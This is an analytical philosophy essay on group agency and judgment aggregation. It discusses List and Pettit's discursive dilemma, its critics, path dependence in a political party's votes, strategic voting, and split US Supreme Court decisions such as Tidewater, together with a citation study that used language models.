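Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts the results about voting but draws a different lesson. He reconstructs List and Pettit's argument as starting from the claim that we successfully ascribe intentions to groups all the time. The impossibility results suggest that these intentions cannot all be both rational and determined by a rule, such as majority voting, that takes the members' attitudes as input. List and Pettit assume that group intentions are rational, and conclude that such a rule does not determine all of them.

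Flanagan replies on List and Pettit's behalf that the premise-based procedure does not refute this. The procedure is a rule that keeps the company consistent, but consistency is not the same as rationality. A rational agent who notices a contradiction in its views thinks about which of them to give up, whereas under the premise-based procedure the company always gives up the same one. List and Pettit describe an alternative, the straw-vote procedure, that leaves more room for reflection. The employees would vote on all four questions, notice any conflict in the results, and then vote on how to resolve it. They might accept the pay cut or decide that the danger is not serious after all. Flanagan points out that the straw-vote procedure is also a rule, and that we don't generally rely on it when we say what a group intends.

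Flanagan mainly objects to a premise that List and Pettit never state, that we can identify a group's intention even if no rule determines it. We can do this with individuals. A prime minister's spokesman can find out what the prime minister intends by asking, and neither of them needs to know anything about neurons. But the company's chairperson cannot ask the company. The chairperson has to look at the employees' votes and know the rule for which combinations of votes are enough for the company to have an intention. Flanagan infers that a rule determines every group intention that we can identify. If group intentions cannot all be both rational and determined by a rule, then they are not all rational.

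Flanagan means only that a group's intentions need not fit its beliefs. Suppose the employees had voted directly on the pay cut and rejected it. Most people would say that the company intended to keep the pay rise, even though majorities of its members thought that the danger was serious, the device effective and the loss bearable. Flanagan notes that people attribute decisions to courts in this way even when the judges' published reasons support the opposite decision. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* uses later citations to test what such decisions stand for. People hesitate, however, to say that a group intends anything if one majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z, and a third prefers z to x. Flanagan therefore thinks that group agency requires a minimal rationality, which rules out circular preferences but allows intentions to conflict with beliefs.

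He denies that the company's intention is irreducible and that group agents have to be rational in the way individuals are. His objection is compatible with the company having an intention that its employees may lack.

The weakest step is the claim that we can identify a group's intention only through a rule. A supplier who receives the order and sees the company cancel the pay rise has good evidence of what the company intends, even without knowing anything about its votes. Flanagan would answer that a group can neither behave nor speak for itself, so someone must know which members' actions count as the company's. But functionalists think that the company's purchases are its behaviour, so this answer is close to what is in dispute.

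Even if he is right, his argument counts against only one kind of irreducibility. A group's intention may always be derivable from some rule, but it could still explain the group's conduct better than the rule and the votes do.

### The 2012 symposium

In 2012 the journal *Episteme* published a symposium on List and Pettit's book. One contribution, *Epistemology in Group Agency* (2012), criticises parts of their account of how well groups form accurate judgments and argues that the same apparatus could be used to improve it. These arguments do not affect the claims that group attitudes exist, that they are irreducible, and that members may lack them.

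In their replies, List and Pettit said that the premise-based procedure had never been their default, and the conflict between the company and all its employees arises only under that procedure. If the employees used the straw-vote procedure, they would probably notice that they all opposed the pay cut and withdraw one of the premises instead. Accepting the cut conflicts with six individual votes: one on each premise and all three on the cut itself. Rejecting the cut and denying that the danger is serious conflicts with only four: A's and C's on the danger, A's on the device, and C's on the loss of pay.

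The company would then agree with all its employees about the pay cut, but it would deny that the danger is serious, although two of the three believe it is. Any consistent position on all four questions overrules a majority on at least one of them. The choice of procedure determines whether the company disagrees with most of its employees or with all of them.

List and Pettit call a form of realism "redundant" if everything it says about group agents could be said in terms of individuals. Sylvan, writing in the symposium, thinks their own arguments leave room for this kind of realism. A group can believe something that few members believe, but its belief may still depend in a simple way on some weaker attitude that the members have towards the same proposition. For instance, each employee might think the pay cut unwise but accept it as the company's position. The company's judgment on the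 cut would then match the employees' acceptance of it, without considering their views on anything else.

This objection grants that the company has a judgment that no employee personally shares, but denies that the judgment is hard to reduce. The employees accept the pay cut as the company's position because of how they voted on the premises, so their acceptance seems to come after the decision and cannot determine it. A defender of reduction could avoid this problem by pointing to something the employees accepted before they voted.

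### Do the members share the intention after all?

*Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form* (Ludwig 2017) takes this route in reply to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who describes a court with the same pattern of votes as the company. Three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the court followed due process. Each judge rejects a different one, so each thinks the defendant should win, but the court finds against the defendant. Himmelreich argues that the court does this intentionally although no judge intends it, so there must be an agent besides the judges.

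Ludwig first separates two meanings of "finds". A judge can find a defendant liable by forming a personal opinion about the facts, or judges can find the defendant liable officially, through a procedure that none of them could carry out alone. The judges can therefore jointly produce an official finding that none of them would reach as a personal opinion, just as four people can jointly lift a piano that none of them lifts alone. On his account, "we lifted the piano" means that each of us, and nobody else, contributed directly to its going up. It doesn't require a further agent who did the lifting.

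He then denies that the judges lack the intention. Before they vote, each intends that they will find against the defendant if all three premises pass, and for the defendant otherwise. Once the premises pass, each intends that they find against the defendant. This is not irrational. Two friends who toss a coin to choose a film both intend to see whichever film wins, and the loser goes along without coming to prefer it. The employees could likewise intend from the start to accept the pay cut if the votes on the three reasons required it.

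This is a good answer to Pettit's claim about the order of events. Suppose the chairperson counts a secret ballot on Friday evening and tells nobody the result until Monday. Over the weekend, the other employees have only a conditional intention and don't know that its condition is met. On Pettit's view, the company already intends to accept the cut. But this supposed intention guides nothing until someone acts on the result, so a functionalist has little reason to insist that it exists.

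Ludwig's reply works less well for judgment than for intention. All three employees may come to intend the pay cut, but none of them thinks it justified. He can say that the company's "judgment" is only an official result, like the court's finding, and so not a belief in the ordinary sense. Whether that is right depends again on functionalism. Ludwig considers a thought experiment by Ned Block in which the population of China operates a body by carrying out the steps of a program, and the body butters some toast. He grants that if functionalism is true, the whole system is an individual agent, and a sentence about what it does is not about what its operators do together. List and Pettit could say the same of "the company accepted the pay cut". Ludwig therefore denies that the members lack the intention and that their acting together requires another agent, but his objection does not rule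 out group agents altogether.

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, rejects collective entities with intentions of their own. She describes a group of hunters, some of whom want to hunt hares and others antelopes. They cannot do both, so they settle on one, perhaps by majority. This synchronises their individual intentions, and all they had to agree on beforehand was that they wanted to belong to the group. She sees no reason to add a collective entity that also has the intention. The employees are a harder case than the hunters because they settle on something that none of them wanted. Synchronisation can explain this only if they had also agreed to follow the voting procedure, which brings her account close to Ludwig's.

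### Why the members go along

Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, argues that whether the employees are rational to carry out a decision they all think wrong affects how much the pay-cut case can prove. He distinguishes two reasons for thinking that we cannot do without group minds.

One argument for group minds is that our best theory might have to refer to them to explain some social phenomenon. Such a theory could allow individual members to be irrational to any degree. But Roth doubts that any social theory is well enough established to overcome people's reluctance to believe in group minds, especially when individualistic theories are available.

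The other reason is practical. People who want their group to achieve its purpose find that they must keep its judgments consistent. This reason has to motivate the individual members, because saying that it motivates the group would assume what the argument is meant to prove. It must therefore be rational for employee C to help impose the pay cut, even though C thinks the loss of pay unbearable. The obvious explanation is that C wants the company to stick to its procedure and intends to do what it decides. But once C and the others have that intention, it explains what the company does, and there is less need to posit a group mind. The gap between the members' views and the group's is therefore weaker evidence of a group mind the more sense it makes for the members to cooperate.

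Roth raises a further difficulty about who carries out the decision. Someone who decides on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday normally treats the matter as settled. If nothing has changed by Saturday and they still consider afresh whether to go, it is doubtful that they ever intended to. Suppose the company has decided to accept the pay cut and a payroll clerk has to put it into effect. Pettit holds that it is always up to the individual whether to act for the group. But if it is up to the clerk, the company does not seem to have settled the matter or to have an intention.

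Saying that another clerk would do it if this one refused doesn't help much, because someone would still have to find and instruct the other clerk on the company's behalf. It also isn't enough that the company can predict that somebody will act. Roth imagines a department that decides its chair should reconsider an appointment, but nobody gets round to telling the chair. If the department's intention were only a prediction, its only failure would be predicting wrongly, but it seems also to have failed to follow through.

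Roth himself suggests that a member can act directly on the group's intention, as people act on their own earlier decisions. The clerk sees that the company has decided and processes the change without asking whether to do so. Much office work gets done this way, and it would allow the company's intention to settle what happens. Roth does not claim to have shown that groups have this authority over their members, and says that he is "not yet convinced" that there are group minds. He denies that the conflict between the employees' judgments and the company's is enough to establish a group mind, but he does not deny that the company has an intention, that this intention is irreducible, or that the employees lack it at first.

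If the clerk treats the matter as settled only to keep the job, an individual's goal explains the action in the usual way. But the clerk may treat the company's decision as reason enough to act, just as a person can act on Saturday because of a decision they made on Tuesday. In that case, the company's intention plays a role that is harder to assign to any of the employees.

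## A political party that decides one issue at a time

The payroll clerk acts on a decision the company made a few days earlier. Groups that last for years build up a long record of such decisions, and eventually an old one will conflict with what most members want now.

Pettit illustrates this with a political party that votes three times in a year. In March it resolves not to raise taxes if it wins office. In June it resolves to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to raise other spending too. Pettit assumes the party won't borrow, so it cannot raise both kinds of spending without raising taxes.

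| | Raise taxes? (March) | Raise defence spending? (June) | Raise other spending? (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | no | yes | no, cut it |
| Member B | no | no, cut it | yes |
| Member C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

Each member has a consistent programme. A would pay for defence by cutting other spending, B would do the reverse, and C would raise taxes to pay for both. But if the party follows the majority every time, it promises two spending increases that it has no money to pay for. If it stands by its March and June decisions, it has to refuse the increase in other spending, although B and C both want it.

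The court and the company voted on the reasons and the conclusion together. Pettit concedes that many groups never do this, because their members often support the same policy for different reasons and see no need to vote on them. The party's members may not have agreed on any reasons in March or June, but those two decisions still serve as premises in September. The discursive dilemma can therefore arise over a year of meetings even if it doesn't arise at any one of them.

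### The order of the votes

If earlier decisions always settle later ones, the party's programme depends on which question comes up last.

| First two votes | What the party must then do | Whose programme this is |
|---|---|---|
| taxes, defence | cut other spending | A's |
| taxes, other spending | cut defence | B's |
| defence, other spending | raise taxes | C's |

The members' opinions are the same in every row, and in each, two of the three oppose the last decision. This is an example of path dependence, in which the result of a process depends on the order of its steps. As in the court, whoever sets the order can choose the outcome, though for a party, events often determine the order.

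Path dependence also complicates the claim that a group's attitudes supervene on its organisation and its members' attitudes. Two parties with the same rules, whose members have the same views on policy, could hold different positions because they voted on the issues in a different order last year. The claim is true only if a group's organisation includes its minutes, or if the members' attitudes include their memories of what the group decided.

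In each row, one member fully supports the party's final programme, so this example does not give the party a view that nobody holds. The pay-cut case does give the company such a view, and the employees could also reach that result gradually. If they voted on the danger in January, the device in February and the loss of pay in March, by April the company would be committed to a pay cut that none of them had ever supported.

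### From past commitments to a continuing agent

Pettit argues that a group with a shared purpose will almost inevitably face such conflicts. To pursue the purpose, its members have to judge what opportunities they have and which means would work. Unlike a tug-of-war team, they usually have to discuss these questions, so the group goes on record with one judgment after another. As these judgments accumulate, fewer answers to new questions are consistent with them, and at some point the majority will favour an answer that is inconsistent with them.

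The party could ignore the record, but it cannot carry out three promises that contradict one another, and Pettit thinks it would become a "laughing-stock" if it tried. It could also cancel an old decision whenever a new majority wanted something else. Pettit allows that a group may sometimes do this, but says nobody could take a party seriously if it always did. A group with a purpose must therefore often let its old decisions settle new questions.

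This is a better reason to call the party an agent than a single odd vote would be. On Pettit's account, an agent keeps its attitudes over time and changes them in ways that make sense. If it believes one thing and learns that a second follows, it comes to believe the second or gives up the first. A single vote cannot show whether a group does this. But suppose the party refuses the extra spending in September because of what it decided in March and June. Those earlier decisions then work like a person's beliefs and intentions, guiding later conduct even when most members would now prefer something else. An outsider could predict the September decision from the first two resolutions, but would get it wrong by polling the members.

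Pettit contrasts the party with the general public. If an opinion poll found majorities for both lower taxes and more spending on everything, nobody could reproach the public, because it has no procedure for correcting the conflict. The party has such a procedure, so voters can fairly hold it to its pledges.

How well this describes real parties depends on how much pressure they are under to be consistent. Pettit admits that a group may decide to live with an inconsistency, openly or covertly. A party can also be vague. If it promises to pay for everything out of economic growth, its critics may not believe it, but it has not strictly contradicted itself. The pressure is probably greater in office, when the party has to write a budget.

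### Voting provisionally

A group that always lets earlier decisions settle later ones is consistent, but it never reconsiders the earlier ones, even when they lead to absurd conclusions. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, quotes Pettit making this objection to voting in a fixed sequence. Pettit prefers the straw-vote procedure, which leaves every decision open to revision.

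The party shows why this may not be enough. In September it can restore consistency by reversing any one of the three majority decisions. Reversing the decision on taxes gives C's programme, reversing defence gives B's, and reversing other spending gives A's. If each member votes for their own programme, the result is a three-way tie. Counting disagreements doesn't break the tie, because any two of the programmes differ on exactly two questions.

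The party can use its record to choose which position to give up. It has already announced its decisions on taxes and defence, so it would lose some credibility by reversing either, but very little by dropping a provisional vote on other spending. Straw votes therefore seem to work best in a group that also gives some weight to its past decisions. If the party treated every vote as provisional for ever, it would have no commitments to be consistent with.

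### When the group learns something new

A group also has to change its mind when it receives new information. Dietrich and List (2024), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, ask whether a group can do this rationally if it forms its judgments by combining its members' judgments. It could let the members revise their own views first and then vote again, or it could take its existing judgments and revise those directly. They call the group dynamically rational if the two methods always give the same result. In symbols, let F be the aggregation rule, let J₁ to Jₙ be the members' sets of judgments, and let J|p be the result of revising the set J on learning p. The condition is then:

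F(J₁|p, …, Jₙ|p) = F(J₁, …, Jₙ)|p

Majority voting does not meet this requirement. Suppose three members of the party's climate committee consider whether carbon dioxide has passed a certain level, whether passing that level would melt the Arctic ice by 2050, and whether the ice will melt by then. All three first think carbon dioxide is below the level, then learn that it is above. The table follows the pattern of votes in Dietrich and List's example, and the arrows mark changes of mind.

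| | Level passed? | Would that melt the ice? | Will the ice melt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | no → yes | no | yes |
| Member 2 | no → yes | yes | no → yes |
| Member 3 | no → yes | no | no |
| Committee, if the members revise and vote again | no → yes | no | no → yes |
| Committee, if it revises its own earlier judgments | no → yes | no | no |

Member 1 expects the ice to melt for some other reason. Member 2 accepts the link between the level and the ice, so now expects the ice to melt too, which creates a new majority for that view. But the committee as a body had rejected the link, so the news gives it no reason to change its view about the ice. The example assumes that everyone changes as few judgments as possible and would sooner change their mind about the ice than about the link.

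Dietrich and List prove that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. It arises whenever the group is judging three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection of them could be. No aggregation rule is then dynamically rational if it satisfies universal domain and systematicity, which also appear in List and Pettit's theorem, and meets three further conditions:

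- Its output is not the same whatever the members think.
- Extra support for a proposition that the group accepts never makes the group reject it.
- The group's judgments are not simply whatever all the members of some fixed subgroup accept.

The proof makes only modest assumptions about revision, namely that anyone who learns something accepts it, changes nothing if they already accepted it, and stays consistent and complete if they were so before. Unlike the earlier theorem, this one does not require the group's judgments to be consistent.

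Giving up systematicity helps again. Dietrich and List show that a premise-based group can be dynamically rational if it also revises its judgments premise by premise. If the committee treats the level and the link as its premises, it will accept the level and reject the link whichever method it uses. But it will have no view on whether the ice will melt, because neither answer follows from those judgments. Such a group may also fail to accept a conclusion it learns directly, since it only derives conclusions from premises. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) offers a solution for groups that judge in probabilities, provided the members' judgments fall within a restricted range and the new information belongs to their "common ground".

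For most ordinary voting rules, then, a group will sometimes have to choose between its record and what its members think after hearing the same news. Dietrich and List take this as further evidence that voting alone rarely makes a group rational, and that the group also needs to deliberate as a body. Their theorem gives no reason to think that following the record leads to truer beliefs. But a group that follows its record can end up with an opinion that every member either never shared or has moved away from after updating sensibly.

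### Who adopts the discipline?

Someone has to decide that the party will stand by its past decisions. If the party itself decides this, it seems to already need the unity that the decision is supposed to create. Townsend raises this objection against Pettit's claim that group agents are "made, not born".

It applies even to the idea that the party has a problem to solve. In Townsend's example, a television station asks three viewers whether it should show Olympic diving in place of one of two regular programmes. Two want the diving, but two oppose dropping the first programme and two oppose dropping the second. This may be awkward for the station, but the viewers have no reason to care, because each is consistent and nobody expects them to give a consistent answer as a group. Perhaps the party's votes look inconsistent only to someone who already thinks of the party as one agent.

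Townsend accepts one answer to this part of the objection, which is that the party's members share an intention to win office, in roughly Bratman's sense. This shared intention consists only of individuals' attitudes, but it gives every member a reason to worry about contradictory promises. Similarly, if the three viewers bought the television station, its scheduling problem would become theirs too.

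Townsend thinks the next step fails. To make the group reason as one, the members would have to turn themselves into parts of its machinery, which they cannot intend to do as agents. Townsend compares them to someone who hopes to discover by accident that their partner is having an affair. Such a person can wish for the accident but cannot intend it, because a discovery they tried to bring about would not be an accident.

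The comparison is not convincing, because people can follow a rule intentionally, whereas an accident is unintentional by definition. Members of an orchestra intend to follow the conductor and are still agents while they do it. Likewise, before any group agent exists, three people founding a party can each intend that they will treat the March vote as settled in September.

One might still worry about a regress, since the founders would need a procedure for choosing their procedure. Pettit replies that members cannot vote on everything, so they have to follow some procedures simply because that is how they do things and nobody objects.

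Townsend suggests that a group becomes an agent partly because other people recognise it as one. This fits political parties well, since journalists and voters quote the March pledge back to the party, which makes the pledge harder to break. But they could not keep doing this if the members never responded, so outside recognition can only supplement what the members do.

Realists can therefore answer the charge of circularity, but their answer strengthens another objection. If the members' own intentions explain how the discipline begins, they may also explain how it continues. Roth made the same point about the employees, whose willingness to cooperate already explained part of what a group mind was supposed to explain.

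### Voting strategically

So far the members have voted sincerely. In the pay-cut case, all three employees have a good reason not to, because they oppose the cut and any one of them can prevent it with a single insincere vote. Each of the three premises passed by two votes to one, so if employee A falsely votes "no" on the danger, that premise fails and the company keeps the pay rise. B and C can each do the same with a premise they accept.

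An employee who does not know how the others will vote, and who cares only about stopping the cut, should vote "no" on everything, because a "no" can never help the cut to pass. If all three do this, the company rejects the cut, as they all wanted. But it does so on the grounds that the danger is not serious, that the device does not work and that the loss is unbearable, and two of the three employees disagree with each of these reasons.

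Members can also plan ahead. Suppose member C cares more about other spending than about defence. If C votes against the defence increase in June, the increase fails by two votes to one. The party can then raise other spending in September without breaking its tax pledge.

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List distinguish between opportunities to manipulate a vote, which depend only on the aggregation rule, and incentives to do so, which also depend on what the members want. They prove that for linked questions like these, every rule that meets some mild conditions gives somebody an opportunity to manipulate the vote, unless one member dictates the result.

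The same difficulty arises for quantities, which matter more than yes-or-no answers in a real budget. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that averaging invites exaggeration, because a member who finds the average too low can raise it by reporting a figure higher than they believe. A group can prevent this by adopting the middle estimate instead, but then its figures may be inconsistent. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. The middle estimates are 106,000 euros, 26 million workers and 2,900 billion euros, but the first two multiply to 2,756 billion. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more quantities constrain one another in this way, no rule can prevent manipulation while also handling every combination of consistent estimates, always giving consistent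 results, treating members equally, and being neutral between any two sets of estimates that divide the group.

Whether members use their opportunities to lie depends on what they want. Dietrich and List call voters "reason-oriented" if they mainly want the group to share their view of the premises, and "outcome-oriented" if they mainly care about the conclusion. Premise-based voting gives reason-oriented voters no incentive to lie: if A wants the company to acknowledge the danger, voting "no" on the danger would be self-defeating. Outcome-oriented voters do have an incentive to lie, and when they all act on it, the premise-based procedure gives the same result as a direct vote on the conclusion.

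### Moen's case against group agents

In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) uses these results to argue that explanations should return to individuals. A committee of three votes on whether a lecturer teaches well, does good research and deserves tenure, and its votes follow the pattern of the contract case. Moen assumes that the members know how many votes each proposition will get. Under the premise-based, conclusion-based and distance-based procedures alike, they refuse tenure if they care about the outcome and grant it if they care about the reasons. The members' preferences therefore determine the result, and the procedure that was supposed to give the committee a mind of its own makes no difference.

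Even so, the group's judgment can still differ from its members' judgments. When the committee members care about the reasons, they vote sincerely, and the committee grants tenure to someone whom two of the three think undeserving. Reason-oriented employees would also vote sincerely, and their company would accept a pay cut that they all think wrong. Their preferences explain the result, but they still disagree with the company's judgment.

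Moen also argues that strategic voting makes groups hold false judgments, as in the case of the company that denied that demand was falling. In a longer version, a party will support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if it accepts three premises: that emissions cause global warming, that the cuts won't harm the economy, and that they won't restrict liberty too much. All three members accept the first premise. B rejects the second and C rejects the third, and to make sure the party rejects the cuts, both vote "no" on all three. The party then denies that emissions cause global warming, even though every member believes they do.

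This matters because List and Pettit, like Dennett, tie agency to predictability. We expect an agent to believe what the evidence supports, and when it goes wrong, we look for an explanation in its surroundings, such as misleading evidence. But the party's evidence is plain, and all its members accept it. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen compares the party to a computer whose "L" key has stopped working because someone spilled water on it. Nobody could predict the fault from how the computer is meant to work, so we have to look at its parts.

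The example is less damaging than it seems. B could block the policy by voting falsely on liberty, or C by voting falsely on the economy, so neither needs to deny the science. Members who want their party to be taken seriously have a reason to choose one of these lies, which would be less embarrassing. The party's denial is also not so hard to predict from outside. Anyone who knows that a party opposes emission cuts will not be very surprised to hear it question the science, and we often predict individuals in the same way.

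Moen considers this comparison using the example of Linda, who denies that emissions cause warming because she wants to keep consuming as before. Moen replies that Linda, unlike the party, does not contain smaller agents who mislead one another. On Dennett's view, this difference matters only if it makes groups much harder to predict than people. Moen uses constructed cases to argue that it does, but such cases cannot show how often this happens.

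Realists can also appeal to a view that Frank Jackson and Pettit defended in 1992, that explanations at different levels complement one another. Moen does not dispute this in general, but thinks that when members vote strategically, a group-level explanation often adds nothing useful. That is right for some questions, since one has to ask the members to find out why the party denied something they all believe. But an energy company that wants to know how the party will vote in parliament can learn more from its published position than from the members' private beliefs about the climate.

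List and Pettit's remedy for strategic voting is a culture in which members esteem one another for honesty. Moen replies that this works only if the members know one another's real views, want one another's approval and receive it for voting honestly. The last condition fails when most of the group is glad of the lie, as in the pay-cut case, where everybody would thank the liar. List and Pettit admit that it is hard to see how to create the right preferences.

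### When an attitude that every member rejects can last

Suppose the employees vote sincerely and find that their company has accepted the pay cut. If they care only about their pay, they will reopen the question at the next meeting and reverse the decision unanimously. A group can therefore keep a judgment that every member rejects only if something stops the members from reversing it.

A group can hold a judgment that all its members reject because they don't know what the others believe. Moen reports a case from List and Pettit in which every member of a group privately believes something but expects all the others to vote against it. If they prefer conforming to being honest, they all vote against it, and none of them would gain by voting for it alone. The group's judgment may last for years, although one frank conversation could end it.

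Deciding one issue at a time also gives some protection against strategic voting. Dietrich and List note that whether people manipulate a vote depends partly on how much they know about others' judgments. To vote strategically in March, a party member has to foresee the question that will come up in September and guess how the others will answer it. Often nobody can, so the members vote honestly and later discover what they have committed the party to, though they then have many more opportunities to repeal it.

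Whether they do so depends on the consequences. Suppose A leaves the party after June and someone with B's views takes A's place. Every member now wants more spending outside defence, and only C still supports the defence increase that prevents it. They could cancel that increase, so they will refuse the extra spending only if they think breaking a published promise would do more harm than keeping it.

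In that case the members reject the party's position but want the party to stand by it. This is not irrational, just as an employee can think the pay cut is a mistake and still want the company to honour a decision it reached fairly. Moen could correctly say that the members are getting what they want, but they want the party to act on a judgment that none of them shares, and they will probably stop wanting this once the voters have forgotten the promise.

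## Split decisions of the US Supreme Court

Philosophers invented most of the votes described so far, but the US Supreme Court provides real ones. Because its nine justices publish their reasons as well as their votes, anyone can see that the reasons most of them accept sometimes don't support the result.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co., Inc.* (1949), a company from the District of Columbia sued a Virginia company in a federal court in Maryland. Article III of the Constitution lets federal courts hear disputes "between Citizens of different States". Chief Justice John Marshall had held in 1804 that the District was not a state in this sense, so its citizens could not bring such suits in the federal courts of the states until a 1940 Act of Congress allowed it. The Court had to decide whether that Act was constitutional.

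Justice Robert Jackson and two colleagues agreed with Marshall that the District was not a state, but they thought Congress could open the courts anyway under its Article I power to govern the District. Justices Wiley Rutledge and Frank Murphy replied that Article I could not override the limits in Article III. They upheld the Act because they thought Marshall had been wrong and the District did count as a state for this purpose. The four dissenters rejected both arguments.

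| | Does the District count as a state? | Is the power in Article I enough? | Is the Act valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson, Black, Burton | no | yes | yes |
| Rutledge, Murphy | yes | no | yes |
| Vinson, Douglas, Frankfurter, Reed | no | no | no |
| Majority | no (7–2) | no (6–3) | yes (5–4) |

Either ground alone would have saved the Act, so the case has the same form as Kornhauser and Sager's criminal appeal. If the Court had voted on each ground separately, it would have struck down the Act. Rutledge wrote that if he had shared Jackson's view of the word "state", he would have voted the other way, and that he objected to Jackson's theory even more than to Marshall's ruling. In dissent, Felix Frankfurter complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result" that differing majorities of the Court could not support.

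Nobody doubted who had won. Flanagan noted that people attribute a decision to a court even when the court's reasons support the opposite one. Five justices thought the Act valid, so the Court did not reach a result that its members rejected. But it lacked a coherent reason for that result. The three majority positions contradict one another, and no justice held all three. Crediting the Court with a coherent view means attributing to it a reason that most of its members rejected.

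The law professor David Post recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit* that he and Steven Salop named this problem the "Tidewater Paradox" after the case. In 1992 they reported that some later courts had followed the justices' votes on the issues and others had followed the outcome.

### Using citations as evidence

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, an unsigned manuscript, uses the Supreme Court to test List's claim that social science needs group agents. It assumes that judges are best placed to know what the Court has done, and that how they cite its decisions shows what attitudes they ascribe to it.

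The test uses split decisions in which a majority agrees on an intermediate step but not on the reason for it. In *Tidewater*, five justices reversed the lower court because they thought the Act valid, but three of them derived its validity from Article I and two from the meaning of "state". Such a case has a majority holding (here, that the Act is valid) and two premises that only minorities support. The plurality, the largest group on the winning side, relies on one premise, and the concurrence, an opinion that reaches the same result for a different reason, relies on the other.

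If later judges regard the Court as a rational agent, they should assume that it had a reason for its holding. According to the manuscript, they should therefore give equal weight to the holding and the premise behind it. The plurality's premise is the natural candidate, because the justice who writes the plurality opinion announces the judgment on the Court's behalf. If later judges see only a tally of votes, they should give more weight to the majority holding. This test doesn't depend on whether the justices voted sincerely, because later judges go by the published opinions.

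Suitable cases are hard to find because the justices vote only on the outcome, so readers have to infer their views on each issue from the opinions, as Friedman and Weymark (2021) explain in *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court*. A justice whose view on one issue is enough to justify a vote may say nothing about another. Post and Salop argued that Justice Antonin Scalia's silence on one issue hid a dilemma in a 1989 case about a state's immunity from lawsuits. If he had stated his likely view when the justices conferred, some of them might have changed their votes and reversed the result.

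The manuscript starts from a 2014 dissertation by Matthew Hitt, who identified 146 dilemmas among decisions from 1946 to 2010. A reading of all 146 found five with a majority holding of the right kind. OpenAI's o3 model then searched a public database of opinions and proposed 24 cases, of which 15 passed a manual check. Those 15 included four of the five already found, so the total was 16. Two recent decisions were then excluded because the database did not yet include the cases citing them, leaving a sample of 14.

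Another OpenAI model, GPT-5, labelled each later citation of a holding or premise as positive, negative or neutral. The manuscript discards the neutral citations, averages the rest into a score for each holding and premise, and subtracts each premise's score from that of the majority holding in the same decision. Comparing within one decision holds the year, the court and the area of law constant. This matters because split decisions often concern difficult questions, which could make them confusing precedents even if their reasoning were coherent.

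### A small difference

The majority holdings did slightly better than either kind of premise.

| Majority holding compared with | Median difference in score | Higher | Lower | Tied | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality's premise | 0.034 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 0.039 |
| Concurrence's premise | 0.030 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0.009 |

The p-value is the probability, if there were no real difference, of a result at least this favourable to the majority holding. The p-values of 0.036 and 0.010 in the manuscript's text come from a standard approximation, so they differ harmlessly from the exact values in its table.

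The differences are tiny. If a positive citation counts as 1 and a negative one as −1, a difference of 0.034 means fewer than two extra positive citations in every hundred. In *Shady Grove v. Allstate*, which had the largest gap between a majority holding and a plurality's premise, the premise scored 0.2 higher than the holding, the opposite of what was expected.

The comparison with the plurality is more important, but its result depends more on the choice of test. A one-sided test counts only differences in the predicted direction, which is defensible when the prediction came first. A two-sided test would double the p-value to about 0.08, above the conventional limit of 0.05. A simpler test that counts cases and ignores the size of the differences gives 0.073 even when one-sided.

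The majority holding beat both premises in seven of the 14 cases. The manuscript compares this with a benchmark of one half and finds no evidence that the true rate is higher. That benchmark is too demanding, because if the holding and the two premises were equally likely to rank first, the holding would do so a third of the time. Even with a benchmark of one third, the holding would rank first in seven or more of 14 cases by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

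The differences are so small that the citations must be labelled very accurately, and the manuscript reports no comparison between GPT-5's labels and human readers' labels. Random errors would mostly obscure a real difference, but a consistent bias could create a false one, for example if GPT-5 were more likely to label a citation as approving when it cited only a holding than when it discussed the theory behind the holding.

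The comparison also has a flaw that a larger sample would not fix. The majority holding follows from either premise, so it is a weaker claim than both. Anyone who accepts that Article I lets Congress open the courts must accept that the Act is valid, but someone can think the Act valid and still reject that argument. Later judges should therefore tend to treat the holding at least as favorably as its premises, however many justices supported each. This would also be true of a decision by a single judge, since people often accept a ruling while doubting the argument for it. To show that the number of votes matters, the study would need a control group of decisions in which one majority backed both the holding and its premise. If the gap were just as large in those decisions, it would not be evidence about group minds.

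### Whether the Court is a fair test

Even if a better study confirmed that judges discount premises with only minority support, they might be doing so because a legal rule requires it. Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), when no opinion has a majority, lower courts treat the position of the justices who concurred on the "narrowest grounds" as binding. A judge can follow this rule whatever they think about group agents, just as a civil servant may be certain of a minister's reasons and still regard only the signed order as binding.

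List and Pettit's theory also probably does not predict that later judges will give the premises and the outcome equal weight. The Supreme Court votes only on outcomes, so on their account *Tidewater* left the Court with a judgment about the Act but no complete justification for it. They too would expect later judges to hesitate over the premises.

List and Pettit also say that a group must generally avoid such gaps to perform robustly as an agent, which gives the manuscript a partial answer. Philosophers often use courts as examples of group agents, and if the Supreme Court regularly decides without a reason of its own, it is a worse example than they have assumed. But this would not refute the theory for groups that do make their judgments fit together.

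The Court doesn't always do this even with its own precedents. In *Flast v. Cohen* (1968), it allowed taxpayers to challenge certain spending by Congress as support for religion. In *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007), it considered whether they could also challenge spending by the executive branch. Friedman and Weymark set out the justices' views, following the legal scholar David Cohen.

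| | Is *Flast* good law? | Does it apply here? | Can the taxpayers sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four justices | yes | yes | yes |
| Three justices | yes | no | no |
| Two justices | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (7–2) | yes (6–3) | no (5–4) |

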